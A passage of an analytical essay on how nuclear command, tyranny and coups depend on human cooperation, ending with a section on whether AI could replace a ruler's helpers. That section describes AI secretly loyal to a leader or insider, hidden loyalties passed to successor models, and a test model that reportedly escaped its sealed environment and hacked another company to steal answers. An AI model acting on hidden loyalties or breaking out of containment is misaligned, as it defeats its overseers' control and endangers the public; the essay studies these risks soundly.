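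Land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after crews get the order, and submarines need about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the network supporting this procedure has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Many thousands of people maintain the network, but few of them take part in the decision to launch.

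### Where someone could refuse

Launch crews are poorly placed to stop an order. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and two crews are enough to launch all 50, so officers in at least four of the five crews would have to refuse to block the launch. Crews also work in underground bunkers and don't know why the president gave the order, so they can't judge whether it is legal. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people.

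The officers who could stop an order are the head of Strategic Command and those at the Pentagon command centre. They can see whether an attack is really coming. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called without warning to ask for a nuclear strike, he would have wanted to know why. Without a crisis, there is plenty of time to bring in advisers and lawyers. Kehler thought it implausible that officers would simply carry out an illegal order.

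But officers can lawfully refuse only an illegal order. An officer who disobeys a legal one can face five years in prison, or death in wartime. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) states that once the president has decided, military leaders must transmit and implement the order. War also makes many more orders legal. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians and save 170 million Americans. He considered that proportionate under the laws of war if planners could show it would have that effect. Weaver worried little about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, and more about one who is erratic during a war.

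Most safeguards protect against rogue officers and accidents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that reformers now worry more about an unwise first strike by the president. In April 2026 a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped Donald Trump from using the nuclear codes, but Newsweek found nothing to corroborate this, according to the International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*.

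Outsiders know less about the other eight nuclear states. The French president and the British prime minister can each order a launch alone. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a nuclear briefcase, but it is unclear whether the president needs either of the others to launch. In China the decision probably lies with a few top party leaders under Xi Jinping. India and Pakistan assign the decision to committees headed by their prime ministers, though Pakistan's army has great influence over the country's weapons. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons. A North Korean law of 2022 gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over the country's nuclear weapons and provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. At most a few dozen people worldwide have a say in whether to launch.

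### How many people could die

L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, down from more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But the number available for use has been rising. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles. Armed forces have deployed 4,012 of these, and keep 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles on high alert.

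In the best-known models of a large nuclear war, most of the deaths come from hunger. Burning cities send up black smoke, and some of it rises into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. The smoke stays for years and blocks sunlight, so crops fail even in countries that no bomb has hit. Researchers call this nuclear winter.

In 2022, the climate scientists Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the most widely cited estimate of the resulting famine. In their largest scenario, 4,400 warheads fall on cities in the United States, Russia, China and four other countries, kill 360 million people directly and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Temperatures over farmland fall by up to 15°C. After three or four years, crops supply about 90 percent fewer calories than before. By the end of the second year, more than 5 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study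 have no food. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) gives a figure of about 6 billion, roughly the same share of today's population.

These figures assume that countries stop trading food, and that each country gives some of its people just enough to stay active and the rest nothing. This allocation is a way of counting how many people the remaining food could support, not a forecast of how governments would behave. On these assumptions, more than 2 billion people would starve after the largest war between India and Pakistan that Xia's group modelled. But everybody could survive if people ate the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared food evenly around the world. After the largest US–Russian war, there would be too little food even with perfect sharing.

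The main scientific dispute is over the amount of soot, which depends on a chain of quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = *F* × *b* × *s* × *r*

Here *F* is the amount of fuel in the areas that catch fire, *b* is the share of it that burns, *s* is the share of the burned fuel that becomes soot, and *r* is the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere and stays there. If *b*, *s* and *r* were each half of what the modellers assumed, the estimate would fall from 150 million tonnes to about 19 million.

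In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, scientists at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fireball, fires and climate effects of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. They found no nuclear winter. A university group had predicted severe cooling from a similar war. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the difference to the groups' assumptions about the type of fire and the soot it would produce. University scientists objected that Los Alamos had modelled a sparsely built area with too little fuel for a firestorm.

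Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists have divided along institutional lines since the 1980s. Those at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe cooling, and those at the weapons laboratories doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal has influenced their judgement. Scientists broadly agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there.

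Congress asked for an independent review, and the National Academies published it in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided taking sides, but it found that some earlier studies had assumed countries would fire their entire arsenals, when about half was more likely. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. Xia's group used 4,400, more than are now deployed. The committee named fires and human behaviour as the areas of greatest uncertainty.

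A sceptical essay, *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, gives a 90 percent range of 0.004°C to 4°C for the cooling after the next large nuclear war. The models could also underestimate the harm, since they leave out fallout and the loss of fertiliser, transport and social order. They also omit ultraviolet radiation, which would probably kill far fewer people. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century after a war between India and Pakistan.

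Whether nuclear war would break every historical record depends on this dispute. The 360 million direct deaths in the largest scenario would be about eight times the highest estimate for the Great Leap Forward, but only about 4.5 percent of humanity, half the share the Mongols may have killed. To exceed that share, a nuclear war would probably have to cause a large famine.

### When people in the chain hesitated

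On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Orlov recalled that Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface after talking to the political officer and to Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff.

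The popular version, in which three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov alone refused, goes further than Orlov's account. Another submarine commander from the same mission doubted that Savitsky had given such an order, and historians disagree about whether he needed Arkhipov's consent. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov himself said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and the captain might have mistaken this for an attack. In any case, Arkhipov was on that submarine by chance, and the other three submarines on the mission had no brigade chief of staff aboard.

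Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the computers reported one American missile and then four more. He was not certain that it was a false alarm, but he told his superiors it was, because he distrusted the new satellite system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors would probably have looked for confirmation from ground radar before advising the leadership to respond. They might therefore have caught the error without him, although people often credit him with saving the world.

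Arkhipov and Petrov dealt with confusion and false warnings, whereas James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, was worried about the president himself. In Nixon's last days in office in 1974, Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, if the president ordered a nuclear launch. Knight-Boyle reports the story as fact, but no written instruction has come to light. Newspaper accounts from that August were about unusual orders to military units in general, and it is not certain that Schlesinger mentioned nuclear weapons at the time.

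General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, similarly advised officers in the nuclear chain at the end of Trump's first term to call him if a launch order came. Neither he nor Schlesinger had the legal power to block an order, so officers who obeyed them might have been disobeying the president. These stories suggest that a few people can sometimes improvise a check, particularly when there is time to talk, but they are weak evidence that the system has reliable human checks.

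### Titans, monarchs and republics

Günther Anders, a German Jewish philosopher who had fled the Nazis, wrote in the 1950s that the bomb had turned human beings into titans, with a godlike power to destroy everything but otherwise as limited as ever. Webb, in *Günther Anders (1902-1992)*, says his main concern was that people's moral and imaginative capacities had not kept pace with their technology. Jason Dawsey's essay in Against the Current, *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (2026), quotes Anders's view that we can make hydrogen bombs but can't adequately imagine what they would do.

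Anders exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, who piloted a plane in support of the Hiroshima mission and later suffered from guilt. In *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World*, Bellafiore (2026) notes that Eatherly's tasks that day differed little from those on his earlier flights. Anders's fear differs from the fear of amoral leaders. His titans include everyone who lives in the nuclear age, and an ordinary, decent person can take part in a massacre because the work feels routine.

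The literary scholar Elaine Scarry focuses on the few who give the orders. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), she cites Nixon's reported remark to members of Congress in 1974 that he could pick up the telephone and "in 25 minutes 70 million people will be dead". She argues that a conventional war needs consent from the legislature that declares it and from the many citizens who must fight it. Nuclear weapons can be used without either, so she considers a country that has them a monarchy in the matter that counts most. She concludes that they are incompatible with the US Constitution.

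Her argument is strongest for a first strike, which Congress would have time to debate and vote on. It is harder to apply when a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning. Truman also complicates it, because he took sole control to keep the bomb from his generals, which suggests that one person with sole authority can be a stronger restraint than many people who each have some.

In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills claims that the bomb changed the whole presidency. The Manhattan Project spent enormous sums in secret, with almost no oversight from Congress, and he thinks it became the model for the secrecy, intelligence agencies and undeclared wars that followed. Presidents had taken extraordinary powers in earlier wars, so the bomb can't be the whole explanation. But if Wills is even partly right, control over a weapon can gradually give a leader more political power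 without anyone firing it.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a narrower argument in *Bounding Power* (2007), a study of how republics protect themselves from both tyranny and anarchy. He calls control over nuclear weapons despotic because decisions are so fast, one person makes them, and the people who would die have no say at the time. A country can have this despotism and still be democratic in every other respect. He proposes that states restrain one another through arms control that makes the weapons slower to use. Of these writers' arguments, Deudney's fits the evidence best because it doesn't depend on the power to destroy having spread to the rest of government.

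### How far the comparison holds

A leader who starts a nuclear war against another nuclear state can expect to lose his own country and perhaps his life. That threat works on self-interest, so it can restrain even someone with no conscience. The law professor Roberto Tallarita, who compares the making of the bomb with that of superintelligence in *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), thinks this threat has plausibly reduced the risk of another world war. Ross explains that if the more pessimistic climate models are right, even an unanswered attack would starve the attacker's own people, which scientists call "self-assured destruction". A group with AI might face no such threat, although that depends partly on whether AI could disable an enemy's weapons before the enemy could use them.

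Nuclear weapons are also of little use for governing. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin anyway. The Soviet Union had the world's largest nuclear arsenal when it broke up in 1991.

The president still needs other people to carry out a launch order, though very few compared with the hundreds of thousands whom earlier mass killings required. That need could shrink if governments automate more of the steps between order and launch. SIPRI describes growing uncertainty about how far governments are already building AI into nuclear command systems.

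Measured by total harm, AI would give a small group a new kind of power only if it let them kill more people than a nuclear war would. Such a war would kill hundreds of millions by cautious estimates and billions by others. A smaller massacre with AI could still be the deadliest event in history, because nobody has ever fought a large nuclear war.

Nuclear weapons already make extreme harm per participant possible. If 10,000 people on all sides gave, passed on or carried out the orders in a nuclear war that killed 360 million people directly, the ratio would be 36,000 deaths per participant, more than 70 times the highest figure for the Congo Free State. The highest ratio so far may be that of the Hiroshima bombing, which killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people. If about a hundred officials, officers and airmen knew enough to object and could have stopped it, the ratio was 700 to 1,400. Counting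 all of the roughly 1,800 men in the bomber group would reduce it to between 40 and 80. AI could change who has such power. Today it belongs to the leaders of nine states that spent years and large sums on their arsenals, and no company head or cult leader has anything comparable.

Nuclear weapons are weakest as a precedent when it comes to permanence. They have never made a ruler impossible to remove, and even in the worst of these famine estimates one or two billion people survive. If a group used AI to make its rule irreversible, it would achieve something no nuclear state has come close to.

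## Why has no ruler been able to act alone?

A president who orders a nuclear strike still needs officers to pass on the order and crews to launch the missiles, and rulers who killed by shooting and starvation needed hundreds of thousands of helpers. Political theorists explain that coercion itself requires people willing to carry it out. A ruler can threaten to punish a soldier who refuses to shoot, but only if another soldier will carry out the punishment. Ultimately, the threats depend on people who obey for a reason other than force, or who each obey because they expect the rest to.

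### Why the many obey the few

Étienne de La Boétie was about eighteen when he wrote the classic statement of this idea, *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, in the 1540s. He pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands. The eyes that spy on his subjects and the hands that beat them belong to other subjects. La Boétie thought the tyrant would collapse if people stopped helping him, so he did not call for an uprising. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, in Harry Kurz's 1942 English translation.

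La Boétie had several explanations for why people go on serving. Those born into servitude know nothing else, and rulers distract them with feasts and games. But he thought the main explanation was how tyranny is organised. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred people profit under those six, and six thousand under the six hundred, until perhaps millions have some stake in the tyranny. The people closest to the tyrant are also the greatest danger to him. La Boétie noted that most earlier tyrants were killed by their favourites.

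The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the point two centuries later. "Force is always on the side of the governed," he wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government*, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead the Mamluks, his soldiers, "like men, by their opinion". Hume argued that a ruler couldn't rely on fear alone because one man's bodily strength doesn't reach very far. The rest of his power comes from what people believe about him, or what each of them thinks the others believe.

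That last possibility fills a gap in La Boétie's argument. A tyrant is helpless if everyone stops serving him at once, but a person who stops alone goes to prison. A city can hate its ruler and still obey him for years because nobody knows what the others would do. It is therefore misleading to call any one person's servitude "voluntary".

### The ditch that nobody dug

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned these ideas into a theory of how to bring down governments. In *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* (2013), which condenses his 1973 study, he traces a ruler's power to six sources: authority, the number of people who help the ruler, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation. Even punishment requires people to carry it out, and it produces obedience only in those who fear it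 enough.

In Sharp's best example, a ruler orders men to dig a ditch and has them shot when they refuse, but the ditch still isn't dug. Most of what governments want also depends on people's cooperation, because they need people to work, pay taxes and follow rules every day.

The example works less well for a ruler who wants the men dead. He needs cooperation from the people who shoot them, not from his victims. Sharp's theory is therefore a much better guide to ruling people than to destroying them. The social scientist Brian Martin raises a different objection in his review essay *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*. He thinks dividing society into rulers and subjects leaves out structures such as capitalism and bureaucracy, in which many people both give and take orders.

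### Arendt's exception

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, distinguished ruling from destroying more clearly than Sharp did. Her *On Violence* (1969) rejects the tradition, to which Weber belonged, of treating power as command and obedience. She used "power" to mean people's ability to act together, which belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up. Violence relies on tools, so "up to a point" it doesn't need large numbers of people. In Weber's broader sense, both are ways of exercising power.

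Arendt thought governments had always been far better armed than rebels, but that this advantage mattered only while soldiers obeyed. Once soldiers stop obeying, the weapons are useless or change hands, as they did within hours during the Hungarian revolution of 1956. She concluded that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers.

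Arendt allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor completely and could conceivably "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". She took the idea from a 1968 essay by M. W. Thring, who expected robots to make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". Thring was badly wrong about the date, but Arendt's reasoning doesn't depend on it.

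Arendt wrote only that the man with the button could destroy people, not that he could govern them, and elsewhere in the book she insisted that violence can never create power. But she accepted that a gun produces instant and perfect obedience, so a robot army might extract a good deal of labour from people who hated its owner. She also wrote that Gandhi's peaceful resistance succeeded against Britain but would have ended in "massacre and submission" against Stalin or Hitler.

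### What a ruler has to pay

These writers explain why rulers need helpers, but not how many they need or what the help costs. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow and two colleagues set out a mathematical model known as selectorate theory. It has three main quantities:

- *S*, the selectorate, is the number of people with an institutional say in choosing the leader.
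- *W*, the winning coalition, is the number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in office.
- *R* is the money and other resources that the leader controls.

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001) gives examples. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but Saddam's winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and his own clan.

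The leader can spend revenue *R* on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private rewards for supporters, and keeps whatever is left. A rival can offer to spend all of *R*, but supporters who defect to him cannot be sure that he will keep them on. Their chance of a lasting place in his coalition is *W*/*S*, the number of supporters a leader needs divided by the number of people who could fill those places. When *W* is small and *S* is large, each supporter has good reason to stay loyal. Almost any Soviet citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so Soviet leaders could easily replace a disloyal official.

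A lecture from the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023) contains a simplified model with a single contest for office. Suppose that a country has a million people, that *S* is 100,000 and that *R* is $1 billion. Clean water for the whole country would cost $20 million and be worth $1,000 to each person. The rival's best offer is to provide the water and divide the other $980 million among his coalition. To a member of the selectorate who does not know whether he will be included, that offer is worth

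$980 million / 100,000 + $1,000 = $10,800

The leader must give each necessary supporter the same value. Clean water saves him $1,000 per supporter in private rewards, so he gains by providing it only if he needs more than 20,000 supporters.

| Supporters needed | Clean water? | Leader's total bill | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Yes | $510 million | $490 million |
| 1,000 | No | $10.8 million | $989.2 million |
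| 10 | No | $108,000 | $999.9 million |

A leader who must satisfy 50,000 supporters provides water that everyone else can drink too. If he needs only 1,000 supporters, he can ignore the other 999,000 people, even though the water would be worth fifty times what it costs. As the number of supporters he needs (*W*) approaches zero, so does the amount he must spend to satisfy them.

In the 2002 model, the contest repeats forever. A rival can promise immediate payment to the particular people he needs, so those who desert to him risk being left out only in later rounds. If supporters care only about private rewards and value every dollar equally, the leader's bill in each round is

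*m* = (1 − *δ*)*R* / (1 − *δW*/*S*)

where *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much people value next round's payment compared with this round's. With *δ* at 0.9 and the same *R* and *S*, the leader pays about $182 million to keep 50,000 supporters, $101 million to keep 1,000, and just over $100 million to keep 10. That is less than in the simpler model for the largest coalition, but far more for the two smaller ones. The bill never falls below $100 million however small the coalition becomes, because a rival can offer the whole billion at once to the few people who matter. Ten indispensable supporters would get about $10 million each. A single indispensable general would get the entire $100 million.

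The formula stops applying when the leader needs nobody, because there is then no supporter for a rival to bribe or for the leader to pay. In this model, a ruler can gain more freedom by no longer needing the last indispensable person than by reducing the number of such people from a thousand to one.

*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (Gallagher and Hanson, 2015) objects that *S* and *W* are hard to define in autocracies where formal rules matter little, and hard to measure anywhere. Nobody could use these equations to calculate what a particular dictator has to pay his generals. Still, the basic mechanism fits some striking cases. In the Congo, Leopold II depended on a private army, the Force Publique, and presided over a reign of terror. In Belgium, he was a constitutional king who needed parliament's cooperation, and he presided over gradual social reform.

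A ruler may also depend on people other than supporters. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found that governments facing a threat of revolution were more likely to respond with repression if their income required little work from citizens, as with oil revenue or foreign aid. Governments that relied on their citizens' work were more likely to offer public goods and greater freedom. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) found that leaders also provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they rule, although the size of the coalition has a larger effect.

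The Growth Lab talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* also applies the theory to companies. The head of an AI company depends on a board and investors, and sometimes on staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff's importance limited what the board could do and strengthened Altman instead of restraining him.

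### How a coup succeeds

In selectorate theory, supporters compare offers and choose. In a real coup, each officer also has to guess what the others will do. Suppose that, compared with staying loyal, an officer gains *b* by joining a coup that succeeds and loses *c* by joining one that fails. He should join only if he thinks the chance of success is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If failure means execution, *c* might be nine times *b*, and he would need to be more than 90 percent sure. The chance of success depends on how many other officers join, and each of them is also trying to guess who will join.

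For his book *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana and compiled data on coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. He found that most soldiers care less about which side wins than about ending up on the winning side and not having to fight their comrades. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they hurry to seize the radio station even when it has no military value.

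Singh found that about two-thirds of coup attempts by the most senior officers succeeded, as did about two-fifths of those by middle-ranking officers and fewer than a third of those from the lower ranks. Generals can call meetings, issue orders and make a coup look like a decision the army has already made. But a junior officer can come close to succeeding. In April 1967 a Ghanaian lieutenant with about 120 men captured the national radio station in Accra and announced that he had taken power, before other units put the revolt down.

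Senior plotters can also fail if they look unsure of themselves. The men who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB. They let Boris Yeltsin rally opponents in central Moscow, and television showed their nominal leader's hands shaking at a press conference. Commanders began to avoid taking sides, an elite unit refused to storm Yeltsin's headquarters, and the coup collapsed after three days.

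A ruler can therefore lose control of his army within hours, but officers' expectations of each other also often protect him. Even if all of them would like to stop a massacre, each may help carry it out because he expects the others to obey.

### Loyal or competent

Rulers know that their own officers are dangerous, and many choose subordinates with that in mind. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled the resulting trade-off between loyalty and competence in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A capable minister is better at recognising the ruler's enemies, but also better at judging when one of them is strong enough to win, and so when to change sides. A ruler who fears betrayal may therefore prefer a less capable minister. The trade-off tends to be worst for brutal rulers, who can expect prison or death if they fall. They therefore put more weight on loyalty, and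 have fewer people around them who could warn them of a mistake.

Stalin had three of his five marshals killed or tortured to death in the purges of the late 1930s, along with many other experienced commanders. His army then fought very badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. Saddam Hussein promoted relatives, kept tight control over his officers and punished initiative. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) shows that Iraqi units fought much better late in the war with Iran, after Saddam had relaxed some of these controls.

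This trade-off has limited what tyrants can do abroad and what they can build, but it has not reliably protected their subjects. During the Great Leap Forward, officials exaggerated harvests partly because they were afraid to contradict Mao, and their false reports made the famine worse.

### When soldiers refuse to shoot

The best-known evidence that dependence restrains rulers comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least a thousand participants, that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its full aim within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the outcome. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

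Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the number of participants. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000, four times as many as the average violent one, so soldiers and police were more likely to have friends or relatives in the crowd. In Belgrade in October 2000, police largely ignored orders to use force against people demanding that Slobodan Milošević accept his election defeat. Chenoweth quotes a policeman who said he knew his children would be there. Members of the security forces changed sides or refused orders in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about a third of the successful violent ones.

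These figures don't prove that peaceful protest causes soldiers to defect. People may be more willing to protest peacefully when a regime is already weak and its soldiers are wavering. In about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, the security forces stayed loyal and the ruler gave way for other reasons, such as strikes or pressure from business leaders and foreign allies.

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65 percent of them succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 percent after 2010. Only 8 percent of violent campaigns succeeded. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 percent after 2010. Chenoweth thought that campaigns had come to rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes, and that governments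 had learned from past uprisings and used digital surveillance to find organisers.

Some rulers choose security forces with few ties to the people they police. More than 6 percent of Bahrain's population joined the uprising of 2011, well above the share that had usually been enough to bring down a government elsewhere. But the monarchy survived. It had recruited many of its police and soldiers from abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more.

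### The men who could have stepped out

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a case in which refusal was easy, that of Reserve Police Battalion 101. The German unit had about 500 members, mostly middle-aged and many of them working-class men from Hamburg. Browning relied mainly on statements that 210 of the men gave to investigators in the 1960s.

On 13 July 1942 the battalion arrived at the Polish village of Józefów with orders to round up the Jews, send men fit for work to a camp and shoot the women, children and old people. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was visibly distressed. Before the shooting began, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen accepted. Others later hid, dawdled or asked for different duties, but Browning estimated that at least 80 percent of those assigned to shoot kept shooting until about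 1,500 people were dead.

The men did not have to kill to save their own lives. Browning noted that in decades of trials after the war, no defence lawyer had documented a case in which a German was severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He thought the most important reason they killed was conformity, because a man who refused left the killing to his comrades and looked weak in front of them. The historian Daniel Goldhagen used much of the same evidence in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) but blamed a murderous form of antisemitism that he thought most Germans shared. On either explanation, the need for human killers did very little to protect the victims.

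The organisers also learned from the men's distress. In later massacres, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting while the policemen guarded the victims, and the battalion increasingly loaded people onto trains for the death camp at Treblinka. Most of the men found this easier because they did not have to watch anyone die. By the end of 1943 the battalion had helped shoot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 on trains to Treblinka.

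Chenoweth and Stephan's findings are consistent with Browning's. The Belgrade police faced a large crowd of their own people on behalf of a ruler whose time in power seemed to be over. The men at Józefów faced unarmed foreigners whom their government had for years called enemies, and Germany still seemed likely to win the war.

### How strong a brake?

A ruler who wants to commit mass murder doesn't need most people to agree. If about 200,000 Germans took a direct part in murdering Jews, that was roughly one in 400 in a population of 80 million. The rest mainly had to keep working, paying taxes and fighting the war, which they could do without approving of murder or knowing much about it. Even if nine people in ten would refuse to kill, a state that can search the whole population will find many who are willing.

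For the same reason, one person's refusal seldom makes much difference. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, other officers took command, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, on the night of 3 June.

Refusal has worked better when a ruler's orders threatened the people who had to carry them out. On 19 March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of German factories, bridges, railways and power supplies that the Allies might use. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked against the order, as did many officers, local officials and factory managers, and much of what Hitler wanted to destroy survived. Speer later exaggerated his role, and he could not have saved much by himself. These people had served the regime through years of mass murder, and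 many disobeyed only when Germany was the target.

The need for human cooperation has therefore done much to restrain rulers who turned against their own supporters or against most of their people at once, but little to prevent the killing of minorities and foreigners. Even when uprisings and coups ended a tyranny, they often came only after it had killed a great many people. But the need for helpers has made mass killing slower and harder to hide, which has given some victims time to escape. When word of a plan to arrest Denmark's Jews leaked from the German administration in Copenhagen in 1943, Danes helped more than 7,000 people cross to Sweden.

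## Can AI replace the people a ruler depends on?

If AI could do the work of a ruler's spies, clerks, guards and soldiers, and obeyed only him, he would come close to Arendt's man with the push button. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest argument that this could happen. The argument is about AI that outperforms top human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. It addresses who ends up in control of a state, not mass killing.

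### Where the loyalty would come from

In the simplest case, a leader openly has AI systems built to obey him. When a government or company automates its work, someone has to decide whose instructions the new systems follow, and its leader is well placed to choose himself. He might not have to break the law. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson said that current US law might allow the armed forces to program robots simply to follow the president's instructions, whereas American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution.

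An AI's loyalty could also last longer than a person's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime can never be certain that its human supporters are loyal, but it could save a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with new copies.

The loyalty could also be hidden. An AI system might serve the government that bought it well for years, but favour someone else's interests when it mattered, such as those of a company executive, a senior engineer or a foreign spy. Human conspiracies have to stay small, as Aum Shinrikyo's did, because each new member might talk. Copies of one AI system could all share a loyalty without anybody recruiting them. AI also increasingly helps to train its successors, so a hidden loyalty might outlast the system it started in. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a widely used system, but a successful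 attempt would be hard to find.

A small group could also have better AI than everyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use unreleased AI, describes a company executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without supervision, they could gradually start using it for their own ends. Part of this scenario is already ordinary practice. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it only to selected firms. Still, giving access to a whole company and its chosen partners is very different from giving it to a few unsupervised people.

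All of these arrangements require AI that does what its controllers intend, and developers can't yet count on that. In July 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in a supposedly sealed environment. Barath Raghavan and the security technologist Bruce Schneier write in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026) that the model got onto the open internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. It was doing the task in a way OpenAI hadn't intended.

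A plotter would have less control than OpenAI had. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* noted that the plotter would have to trust AI to take power for him, and could not easily have people supervise it at the same time. Autocrats have long had to choose between loyal and competent subordinates. The plotter could face a similar choice with AI, since the AI most capable of winning power for him would also be the hardest for him to check.

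### A coup by machine

Naunihal Singh found that coup plotters win by convincing other soldiers that they have already won. They therefore don't need most of the army. Davidson told Filan that machines making up a tenth of the armed forces could be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing. Military AI that stops acting in a constitutional crisis would help whoever moved first, so it is less safe than it sounds.

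In this route, rivalry between countries pushes armed forces to automate quickly, perhaps before anyone has settled whose orders the machines should follow in a crisis. A head of state, or someone who has secretly made the systems loyal to them, then uses the machines to seize the capital and announce a new government. Holding on to power afterwards has often been harder. Davidson cites Ghana, where military rulers handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with their rule. He thinks sufficiently capable AI could replace the civilians whose cooperation such a government would otherwise need.

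Replacing soldiers and police with machines would matter most when a ruler orders his forces to fire on large crowds of their own people, because that is where human refusal has worked best. A policeman in Belgrade who knew his children were in the crowd had a reason not to shoot that a robot would not have.

The weakest step in this argument is getting control of enough machines. Armed forces buy from many suppliers, and somebody has to fuel, arm and repair the equipment. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. He was writing about AI that acts against everybody's wishes, but a company head who plotted a coup would face many of the same practical obstacles. A president would face fewer, because the armed forces already take orders from him.

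### How an elected leader could remove the checks on him

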